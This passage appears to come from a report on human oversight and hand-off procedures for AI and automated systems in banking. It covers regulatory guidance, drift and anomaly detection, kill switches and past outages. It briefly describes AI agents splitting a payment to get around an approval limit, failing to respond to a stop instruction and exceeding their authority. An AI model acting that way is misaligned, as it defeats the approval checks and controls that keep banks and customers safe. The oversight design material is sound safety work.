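A bank can combine these forms. For small loans, it might let the model decide, use software to watch for an unusual rise in refusals, and let refused applicants appeal. Appeals can also give the bank information its model lacks, such as that a missed payment was part of an agreed payment holiday. They don't help identify loans the bank should have refused, since those borrowers have no reason to complain.

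The Board considers oversight meaningful only when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A duty manager who can see a fault but needs a director's permission to stop the system lacks the authority. The draft also recommends that the people who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it.

AI agents need further limits. The June draft warned that they could depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Besides human approval for large transactions, the draft suggested keeping agents from operating payment systems directly, recording each step they take, and defining triggers for changing the form of oversight. For example, an agent might normally work with a human on the loop but switch to a human in the loop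 when its error rate rises.

#### What changed in October 2026

The Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA reports that the Board strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks that agents bring. There were three main changes:

| Subject | June draft | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | People should approve an agent's high-risk actions at suitable checkpoints | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval |
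| High-risk uses | Oversight should reflect a system's importance and risk | More intensive human oversight is critical for higher-risk uses |
| How to think of agents | Firms should adapt staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Firms should recognize that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |

The final guidance keeps the draft's main approach. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the level of oversight should still depend on a system's importance, risk, autonomy and complexity, and on how well people can explain how it works.

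Approval rules that work for employees may not work for AI agents, even if a bank calls them "synthetic employees". Suppose a bank requires approval for any payment above £10,000. An employee who has to pay a supplier £30,000 would normally understand that she shouldn't split it into three payments to avoid the rule. An agent with the goal of paying all suppliers by noon might split it, because each payment is within its limit. A better rule would also count the total that the agent sends to each recipient in a day.

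Triggers based on totals are useful for other actions too. The agent that froze thousands of accounts could be allowed to freeze 50 in an hour before needing a person's approval to freeze more. The bank must also decide what the agent does when nobody replies, since a crisis may produce hundreds of requests at once. The agent should normally wait for approval to make a large payment, but if it suspects a theft in progress, it might hold that one payment and leave the rest of the account open.

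A bank needs to review these triggers as its agents change. The final report warns that new prompts or tools can change an agent's actions and capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An agent that could only read customer records in March may be able to close accounts by June. The bank should ask the four questions again before granting that access.

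The guidance isn't binding. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) said the draft created no new international standards but was likely to influence how regulators supervise banks. The guidance also leaves each firm to set its own thresholds, so a bank still has to justify the ones it chooses.

### Where the law requires a human role

Some decisions need a person involved even when the cost rule favors the system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Freezing a bank account could well count too, but briefly delaying a card payment probably wouldn't.

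There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, another law authorizes it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Under the first and third, the bank must still let the customer ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A lender may therefore be able to refuse applicants automatically, but it needs staff who can reconsider those refusals. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that these staff must have the authority and competence to change the result.

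A lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on a computer's answer. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A loan officer who rejects nearly everyone with a low score may therefore not provide enough human involvement.

Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for a crisis. A bank generally has one month to respond to a customer's request, and can take two more if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary. A lender that tightens its automatic cut-off during a recession should expect more requests for human review and plan staffing for them. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but customers can still ask for human intervention in significant automated decisions.

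The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires such a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The bank must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, so a human on the loop can be enough.

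These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so lenders can't wait until then to provide human review of refusals.

The Act's high-risk category doesn't cover every system that could do serious harm in a crisis. It excludes AI that detects financial fraud, and it covers credit scoring for individuals but not for companies. It also doesn't cover automated systems that manage a bank's cash, although a mistake by one could leave the bank unable to make its payments.

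## Detecting that a system is outside the conditions it was built for

Once a bank has chosen which decisions people should take over, it needs to know when they should do so. Staff can get a warning from the data entering a model, the model's outputs, the outcomes of earlier decisions, or news about the outside world. The delays in the table are approximate.

| Source | What staff might see | Usual delay | Main weakness |
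|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | A jump in first-time online orders | Minutes for card payments, days or weeks for loan applications | Data can look normal after their meaning has changed |
| Model outputs | A jump in the share of payments that a filter blocks | As for incoming data | Changes in different inputs can cancel out |
| Realized outcomes | Trading losses, confirmed thefts, loan defaults | A day for trading, days or weeks for theft, four months or more for loans | Much of the damage has already happened |
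| Outside news | A government order to close shops | Minutes, and often before the data change | News doesn't show which systems will go wrong, or how badly |

The delay in detecting a change in incoming data or outputs depends mostly on volume. A bank with 100,000 payments a day handles about 70 a minute, enough to notice a large change within an hour. A lender that makes 2,000 loans a month makes fewer than 100 on a working day, and may need weeks to distinguish a small change from random variation.

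People can learn from the news that conditions have changed before there is anything to measure. On 17 March 2020, the British government announced that mortgage borrowers could take three-month payment holidays. A lender could have decided that evening to stop trusting clean payment records from April onwards.

### The population stability index

Banks most often check for drift with the population stability index, which compares the current spread of a model's scores with the spread when they built the model. Staff sort the scores into bands. If e is the share of cases they expect in a band and a is the current share, the index is

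PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. No band can make the total smaller. If a band has grown, the difference and the logarithm are both positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative, so their product is positive either way.

Suppose a lender chose its bands so that a quarter of applicants fell into each, and the shares are now 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

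| Band | Expected share | Current share | a − e | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Fairly safe | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Fairly risky | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Riskiest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.23 |

By custom, an index below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model. The lender's index of 0.23 is just below 0.25, although its riskiest band has grown by 60%. If the four bands default at rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the lender accepts every applicant, it should now expect 490 defaults in 10,000 loans instead of 375.

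Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the customary levels to an example by Lewis, who named the index in 1994. They call the levels arbitrary because the levels don't depend on how large a shift a bank can tolerate or how many borrowers it has.

The index's reliability depends heavily on the number of borrowers. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten bands, and the index reached the alarm level of 0.25 in 24% of them even though the population had not changed. With 500 borrowers and a real, moderate shift (a true index of 0.1), it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. The larger samples measured the shift more accurately, but 0.1 is below the alarm level. If a shift of that size would harm a bank, the bank needs a lower alarm level. A bank with only 50 borrowers needs more data before it can trust the index.

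Potgieter and colleagues propose adding up (a − e)²/e instead, with an alarm level that depends on the number of borrowers and bands. The bank chooses the largest shift it can tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points, and staff then test whether the shift is larger than that, allowing for chance. The bank can create a traffic-light system by setting a smaller tolerance for amber and a larger one for red.

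A bank can also express this tolerance as a limit on the change in the average default rate. If no band's share moves by more than five percentage points, the average can't change by more than 5% of the sum of the bands' default rates, or 0.75 percentage points in the example. The average has risen by 1.15 points and two bands' shares have moved by 15, so the shift is far outside the tolerance.

#### What the index cannot detect

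The index would also be 0.23 if the shares were reversed, falling from 40% in the safest band to 10% in the riskiest, so staff have to check the bands to see whether applicants have become riskier or safer.

A more serious problem is that the index doesn't use outcomes. If every band keeps its 25% share but all the default rates double, the index is zero while expected defaults rise from 375 to 750 in 10,000. Payment holidays can have this effect because they hide missed payments.

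Changes in the inputs can also cancel out. If applicants' incomes fall but they also have fewer recorded missed payments, their scores may stay the same. Applying the formula to each input separately would reveal both changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a related method, which compares how much each input contributes to the model's outputs now with how much it contributed in the training data. This could show a bank that its fraud scores now depend mostly on whether an order is the customer's first online. But the method calculates contributions from only the inputs and the model, so it can't show that a first online order has become a weaker sign of fraud.

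### Unfamiliar single cases

The stability index describes a group of cases. To decide whether a person should review a single payment, a bank needs to know whether that payment resembles anything in the training data.

The model reports its confidence with every decision, but that confidence can be high even in conditions the model wasn't built for. The flood volunteer with 20 new payees received a fraud probability of 99.8%, so a bank that sent only uncertain cases to staff would never send them hers.

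Distance from the training data is a better guide in her case. The most similar customers in that data had 16 fewer new payees than she did, while nearly every ordinary customer has an exact match. When a model uses several inputs, staff can put them on a common scale and measure the average distance to, say, the ten most similar past cases.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, compared 17 ways of detecting unfamiliar cases on 14 tables of data. They hid one category of case from the model, then checked whether each detector could distinguish that category from ordinary cases. All the test cases came from people, groups or periods that the model hadn't seen. For a bank, this is like telling a new kind of customer from a new customer of a familiar kind.

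Their main measure is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar case as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

| Method | Average over 14 tables | Worst table |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 56.6% | 13.1% |
| Distance to similar past cases | 74.2% | 48.5% |
| CCD, the method of Wu and colleagues | 81.8% | 48.8% |

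On average, the model's confidence was barely better than guessing at detecting the hidden category. On four tables it scored below 25%, because the model was more confident about the hidden category than about ordinary cases. On a table of hand gestures, its typical confidence was 98% for people it had seen before, 51% for new people making known gestures and 76% for the hidden gesture. If a bank used a model like this and sent the least confident cases to staff, they would mostly be reviewing ordinary new customers.

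CCD corrects for this by removing groups of known people from the reference data and measuring how unfamiliar they then appear. This shows how unfamiliar an ordinary newcomer looks, which CCD uses to adjust three distance measures and the model's confidence before combining them.

A bank that buys such a detector should test it on new customers. When Wu and colleagues tested eight detectors on people from the model's training data, the detectors scored 5 to 16 points higher on six tables than they did on new people. Testing this way makes a detector look better than it will be in use.

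The study is an imperfect guide for banking because it used general data and a type of model that makes predictions from examples supplied with each request. The problem with newcomers was smaller in conventional models. Even the best method did no better than guessing on its worst table. Some of the most dangerous cases in a crisis also look entirely familiar. A borrower with a steady salary record who lost her job yesterday has the same data as thousands of good borrowers, so a detector that uses only those data cannot identify her.

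A bank can also detect a change in conditions by counting unfamiliar cases. It can set the distance limit so that 1% of payments exceed it on a normal day. If 4% exceed it one morning, customers or their data have changed, and staff can tell this before checking any individual payment.

### False alarms and late detection

A low alarm level detects trouble early but causes more false alarms. Take the fraud filter from earlier, which raises about 590 alerts on an ordinary day and 3,090 after customers change their habits. Suppose the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100, so about two thirds of ordinary days fall between 490 and 690. Suppose also that when habits start to change, the average count rises by 100 a day until it reaches 3,090.

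| Trigger | False alarms on ordinary days | Day on which the average passes the trigger | Extra alerts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 alerts | About 50 a year | Day 2 | 300 |
| 800 alerts | 6 or 7 a year | Day 3 | 600 |
| 900 alerts | One in three years | Day 4 | 1,000 |
| 2,950 alerts (five times normal) | Practically none | Day 24 | 30,000 |

A trigger set at five times the normal rate works when a filter suddenly blocks ten times as many payments as usual, but it responds much too slowly to a gradual change. Lowering the trigger to 900 alerts would prevent about 29,000 of honest customers' payments from being wrongly flagged, but it would cause one false alarm every three years.

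Real alert counts jump on paydays and before Christmas, so staff should compare each day with similar days in earlier months or years. A bank also tracks many measures at once. If it tracks 200 and each gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, staff will get one every five days on average and may stop taking alarms seriously.

The best threshold also depends on what the alarm sets off. If each alarm only leads an analyst to spend half an hour checking a sample of alerts, 50 false alarms a year take only 25 hours of work. If the alarm stops all payments, one false alarm in three years may be too many. A bank can therefore use a low threshold for a quick check and a higher one for handing control to people.

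The Financial Stability Board recommends setting performance thresholds before a system produces its outputs, rather than deciding what counts as good enough after seeing the results. In a crisis, managers who badly want to keep the system running could easily convince themselves that a looser threshold is acceptable.

### Adding a list of events

The same alert count can mean different things on different days. Suppose that on an ordinary day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that customers have recently changed their habits enough to mislead the filter. The count passes 800 on 1.8% of days without such a change and, say, 90% of days after one. When it passes 800, the chance that habits really have changed is

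(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.018) ≈ 5%

Suppose the government closed all shops yesterday, and staff already thought there was a 50% chance of a change before they saw the count. With the count included, the same formula puts the chance at 98%. A count of 800 therefore justifies a quick check on an ordinary day, but it justifies handing control to staff after the shops have closed.

A bank can prepare for this with a list of events and the systems that each would affect:

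| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| The government closes businesses or subsidizes wages | Credit models and fraud filters |
| Lenders offer payment holidays | Any model that uses missed payments |
| Another bank fails | Cash forecasts and trading limits |
| A government announces sanctions | Payment screening |
| A major supplier has an outage | Every system that uses its data or software |

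When a listed event happens, staff switch to the lower triggers for those systems and check them more often. Someone has to watch for these events at all times, including nights and weekends. For some events, the bank shouldn't wait for a statistical signal. For example, once lenders start recording deferred instalments as paid, the stability index may never show a problem, so the bank should start reviewing the credit model when payment deferrals are announced.

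No list of events will include every unprecedented one, so the list should end with a general entry, such as any event that leads a government, central bank or other large bank to take emergency measures. Other banks may also notice trouble first. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes firms sharing information about near misses and deteriorating or unusual AI performance, which could warn a bank before its own data change.

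### Who may declare a hand-off

The duty manager, or a named deputy, should have the authority to declare a hand-off, because a risk committee that meets once a month can't respond in time to a bank run that starts between meetings. Staff who handle individual cases may notice a problem before it shows up in any statistic. For example, an analyst who has released 20 legitimate payments in a row knows something is wrong with the filter that held them. These staff therefore need a direct way to reach the duty manager.

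The duty manager must be able to act before data confirm her judgement, because for some decisions the confirmation comes far too late. For example, a lender might make 2,000 loans a month, with the same profits and losses per loan as in the earlier examples. At a default probability of 3%, the average loan earns £160, but if a recession raises the probability to 8%, the average loan loses £240.

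| | No recession | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Lending continues for a month | £320,000 profit | £480,000 loss |
| Lending pauses for a month | Nothing | Nothing |

Pausing is the better choice if the chance of a recession is above 40%, so the manager doesn't need to think a recession is more likely than not. If she waited for the first default on a loan made on 1 March, the lender would keep lending until the end of June and lose about £1.9 million.

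This calculation leaves out applicants who need the money and would repay it, so a stricter cut-off may be better than a full pause. It also depends on an honest estimate of the chance of a recession, which anxious managers can exaggerate. A bank can limit the damage by letting the duty manager impose restrictions for 24 hours, after which a more senior group must confirm or lift them. She should write down her reasons at the time. If the bank punishes her for a reasonable false alarm, the next manager will probably wait for proof.

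### What American guidance asks of monitoring

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on bank models until 2026. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

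The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. Banks should also compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the results stay outside its own thresholds, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance suggests preparing procedures for responding to problems, but sets no alarm level or fixed frequency for checks.

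Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces content such as text. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. A bank that monitored only what the guidance covers could easily miss the failures of rules and agents described earlier. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

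The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with "Super Intelligence", a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may look more closely at payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds. They may consider how serious and reversible an action is and how much autonomy the system has. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

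The OCC's AI supervisory framework creates no new requirements. Its considerations include ongoing monitoring and procedures to suspend AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. All three American agencies were already asking banks how they monitor agents' actions and how they can shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report carried in October by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

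### What British guidance asks of monitoring

After its pandemic survey, the Bank of England concluded that banks needed to monitor machine-learning models more continuously, because one-off testing could not keep up with changes like those in the pandemic. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, now covers monitoring in Britain and took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, as the regulator's *PS6/23* (2023) explains, so many smaller lenders fall outside it.

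According to *PRA issues supervisory statement SS1/23*, a summary by the software company CIMCON, the guidance treats performance monitoring as part of independent validation. It also says banks should restrict the use of models with known deficiencies where appropriate, and have a process for telling the responsible people about problems.

Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation draft (2022), a bank would set a maximum tolerance for how far a model's performance may depart from expectations. If the model crossed a defined trigger, the bank would respond with measures such as an alternative model, closer review or more frequent monitoring, and might then recalibrate or rebuild the model. These steps would suit a fraud filter as well as a capital model, but the bank would still have to choose the tolerance and triggers. For loans, it would also need triggers that don't depend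 on defaults.

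## Stopping a system, working without it and returning to it

When a trigger goes off, the duty manager usually has to act before she knows what has gone wrong. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. Agreeing in advance on the steps and their order helps people limit the damage before they investigate.

### The hand-off in order

Suppose a bank's fraud filter starts holding every payment at 10:00 on a weekday. The hand-off then has seven steps:

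1. The duty manager declares the hand-off. She names the system, the person in charge and the time of the next review, so that two managers don't give conflicting orders.
2. She restricts or stops the filter.
3. Payment staff find out which payments were under way and deal with each according to how far it had got.
4. They start the fallback, which here is a few rules against large transfers to new recipients.
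5. The bank tells its staff, then its customers. Branch and telephone staff need to know first because customers will ask them. The message should cover which payments are late, when the bank will give more news and whether to try again, or many customers will send the same payment twice.
6. Staff record each decision with the time, the reason and the information they had. The bank needs these records to correct mistakes, and to keep emergency decisions out of the model's training data until someone has checked them.
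7. The bank returns the filter to service in stages, once it has evidence that the filter works.

Steps 3 to 6 overlap in practice, and recording starts with the declaration.

### What a kill switch has to reach

A kill switch that sends an AI agent an instruction to stop works only if the agent still responds. Blocking the agent from outside is safer, for example by having the payment system reject its password. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests giving every agent its own identifier, which would also let a bank cut off one agent and leave the others running.

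Blocking an agent at 10:40 may not cancel a transfer it scheduled for 15:00, or stop a second agent it has given a task. The off switch has to do both. It should also leave the agent's records intact, because staff will need them to work out what the agent did.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm too. Suppose an agent freezes an account, opens a case for an analyst, and then writes to the customer. If the switch cuts it off after the freeze, the customer has no access to her money and no analyst knows about it. Engineers can prevent this by making the agent open the case first.

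If a supplier runs the system, the bank may not be able to shut it down itself. The OCC's November framework for examiners encourages banks to consider whether they have enough rights to restrict or terminate a supplier's system, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that a bank may document, before it deploys a system, when it might have to suspend it. The framework also envisages an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, permissions and fail-over arrangements. A bank should add the names of the people who can shut down each tool, as a lawyer recommends in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*.

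### A full stop or a gradual restriction

A bank can restrict a system by lowering its limits, letting it serve fewer customers or requiring approval for each action. In the earlier example, the fraud filter wrongly flags about 3,000 genuine payments a day and misses 10 of 100 frauds after customers change their habits. Blocking a genuine payment costs £50 and missing a fraud costs £2,000. If the bank used the filter only for large transfers to new recipients, it would wrongly flag 600 genuine payments a day and catch 70 of the 100 frauds.

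| Option | Genuine payments blocked | Frauds missed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the filter running | 3,000 | 10 | £170,000 |
| Turn it off, with no fallback | 0 | 100 | £200,000 |
| Use it only for large transfers to new recipients | 600 | 30 | £90,000 |

Here, turning the filter off would be even worse than leaving it alone. Turning it off becomes cheaper only when it blocks more than 3,600 genuine payments a day, and thieves may well try more often once they notice the filter is off.

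The right restriction depends on the fault. Lower transaction limits help when larger transactions do more harm. If a credit model has gone wrong only for borrowers on payment holidays, the lender can stop using it for them and keep using it for everyone else. Having staff approve each action works for a system that takes a few important actions, such as an agent that proposes 20 account closures a day. It would not have worked for the agent that froze 3,000 accounts a day, because checks of ten minutes each would have taken 500 hours a day.

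A full stop is better when staff don't know what is wrong, because they can't tell which restriction would help. It is also better when losses mount quickly. Slowing Knight's system to a tenth of its speed would still have cost about $1 million a minute. During a cyberattack, the attacker may be able to change the limits. An AI agent may also find a way around them, like the one that split a £30,000 payment into three. A full stop is also easier to check, because the number of new transactions should fall to zero.

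Stopping the whole system also halts wages and other payments that it was handling correctly. A bank can reduce this harm by stopping everything it can't reverse, then restarting the parts that staff understand. The Financial Stability Board's draft similarly describes confining a system to lower-risk work until concerns about it ease.

### Transactions already under way

When the filter stops, the status of some payments will be uncertain, and treating them all alike could result in money being sent twice or not at all.

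| State of the payment | Main danger | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | It misses a deadline | Pass it to the fallback, urgent payments first |
| Held by the filter | An honest customer goes unpaid, or a thief gets through if staff release everything | Check it again under the fallback's rules |
| Sent, but with no confirmation | The bank pays twice | Ask the payment system for its status before sending it again |
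| Completed | The decision was wrong and has already taken effect | Put it on a list for correction |

Each payment needs a unique reference that stays the same if staff send it again, so that the receiving system can reject the duplicate.

The list of completed payments matters because a bank that compensates only customers who complain will miss those who didn't notice the mistake or gave up waiting on the telephone. Under the OCC's framework, banks may identify everyone affected by a "misfire", assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the corrections are complete, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). They can do this only if the system keeps good records. National Law Review describes the standard as records sufficient to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

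### What the person taking over must be shown

The Citigroup trader's 711 lines of warnings were no help. Someone taking over a failing system needs much less text, and most of it should fit on one page:

- what the system has stopped doing and what it is still doing
- when the trouble began, and any change to software, data or settings shortly before
- how many cases are waiting, how much money they involve and when the next deadline falls
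- which transactions have an uncertain status
- the facts of each case, with missing or out-of-date data clearly marked
- what colleagues have already tried
- what she may decide alone and whom to call about the rest

The deadline matters as much as the size of the queue. A manager with 7,000 waiting payments should act differently if 2,000 of them are wages due at noon. The record of attempted repairs could have helped at Knight, where one repair made the losses worse.

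In its framework, the OCC also expects a reviewer to have the expertise, authority and capacity to reject or halt what a system does, National Law Review reports. The bank should keep the instructions and telephone numbers on paper or on separate equipment, because the failure may also make on-screen copies unavailable.

### Why fallbacks fail

A fallback can be useless for years without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it while the main system works. It may run on the same network as the system it replaces, or depend on the same supplier, login service or database. The people who knew the manual procedure may have left, and those who remain may be out of practice.

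The procedure may also have worked only in a small test. If five people can process 50 payments an hour by hand, a bank that receives 100,000 payments a day, or about 4,200 an hour, would need about 420 people working at the same rate. Three well-documented failures show how these weaknesses can combine.

#### TSB, April 2018

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its customer records to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred correctly, but the platform began to fail as soon as customers used it. Branch, telephone, online and mobile banking all had problems, so customers who couldn't log in had no reliable alternative. In June, TSB's chief executive told Parliament that fraudsters had taken money from 1,300 customers. The bank received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in compensation and did not return to normal until December.

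Once customers had made payments on the new platform, the old records no longer showed the right balances, so the bank could not simply switch back to the old platform. An old platform stops being a usable fallback within hours unless the bank keeps copying new transactions to it.

The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the failure for TSB's board and reported in 2019 that important performance tests had covered only one of the platform's two data centres. In December 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £48.65 million for failing to organize and control the migration properly and failing to manage the risks of outsourcing the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure the supplier was ready.

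#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 referred to a 21st item of data when the company's program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing item and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Customers of Capitec in South Africa and Commonwealth Bank in Australia were among those who had trouble making payments.

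Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many of them crashed again at every restart, before they could receive a fix. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. If a bank kept its keys on a Windows server, that server might have crashed too.

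If a bank had 20,000 crashed computers and each took 15 minutes to fix, the repairs would take 5,000 hours of work, or about three working days for 200 technicians. During that time, many of the people meant to take over from the software would have no computer to work on.

*Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues at the Bank of England, discusses the wider danger that one fault can disrupt many firms at once when they rely on the same technology. A bank that planned to send urgent payments through another bank might therefore find that bank unavailable too. The Financial Conduct Authority's review of the incident, published in October 2024, found that firms which had already mapped the systems behind their important services were better placed to decide what to restore first.

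#### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services rents computing power to other companies, including banks. On the morning of 20 October 2025, British time, a fault at its data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world. Some customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland could not use online banking.

Amazon attributed the fault to automation. Two copies of a program were updating the directory that other computers use to find a widely used database. One copy ran slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. The other then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left the database's entry empty. The software couldn't repair this, so engineers restored the entry by hand.

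The database was working again in less than three hours, but full recovery took about 14. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. It fell so far behind that attempts expired before finishing and had to be queued again. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited new requests, restarted selected machines and relaxed the limits over several hours. They also turned off the faulty directory automation worldwide until they could fix it.

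A bank can overload its own systems in the same way if it releases a morning's held payments at once. After the outage, the chair of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why the government had not designated Amazon a critical supplier to the financial sector, a designation that would let regulators supervise its services to banks directly. European Union authorities designated Amazon's cloud business and 18 other suppliers in November 2025, through a process that began before the outage.

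### What supervisors asked for in 2026

In 2026, supervisors worried about attackers who use AI and about banks' own AI agents exceeding their authority. According to Khaleej Times, the three American agencies asked in October how banks can shut agents down, what limits banks place on them, and whether banks can trace and audit an agent's decisions. The agencies were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do.

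The OCC's framework is more specific about tools, mentioning circuit breakers (which automatically stop a system when it passes a limit), rate limits, restricted permissions, fallback procedures and ways to suspend or terminate an agent. According to National Law Review, these tools are needed because an AI system can do harm while working normally in the technical sense. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for agents among the framework's notable themes. The framework sets out four illustrative tiers and places a system in the most critical one when it has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances.

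British supervisors have concentrated on recovery. They are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" systems, which are completely independent of a bank's main technology and can take over if attackers compromise it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). She wants core services across the financial system to have these backups, since one bank's recovered payment system is of limited use if the other banks are still down.

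Khaleej Times reports that such systems are expensive and that British authorities intend to work with banks on them without imposing new requirements. The systems would help against failures like CrowdStrike's if they ran on different software, but not against a credit model's errors in a recession, because a clean copy of the model would make the same errors.

The European Central Bank was more prescriptive. On 7 July, the chair of its Supervisory Board wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit action plans with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, banks were to focus on fixing vulnerabilities, detecting attacks and checking their suppliers. Over a longer period they were to improve their response and recovery, and Buch called regular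 tests of backups, failover and restoration essential. According to Khaleej Times, supervisors were also asking euro-area banks to show that they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and significant gaps remained at some banks.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the European letter sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts", according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. A deadline at least forces banks to produce a plan, though a plan doesn't show that recovery works. The Bank of England warned in July that more frequent fixes could cause disruption if banks manage the changes badly, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The TSB and CrowdStrike failures both began with a change meant to improve a system.

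The European Central Bank promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with banks. Since the deadline, its latest regular review has found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). Those results come from the annual assessment of banks, so they can't show whether the October plans made any difference.

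### Duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Several of its articles bear directly on a hand-off:

| Article | What a bank must do |
|---|---|
| 11 | Keep continuity and recovery plans and test them at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems; keep records while a plan is in use |
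| 12 | Set recovery times for each function; restore its own backups on systems physically and logically separate from the original; check the data afterwards |
| 14 | Have plans for informing staff, customers and other affected parties |
| 19 | Report major technology incidents to its supervisor |
| 26 | If its supervisor selects it, undergo a test that imitates a real attacker at least every three years |
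| 28 | Have exit plans for suppliers that support critical or important functions |

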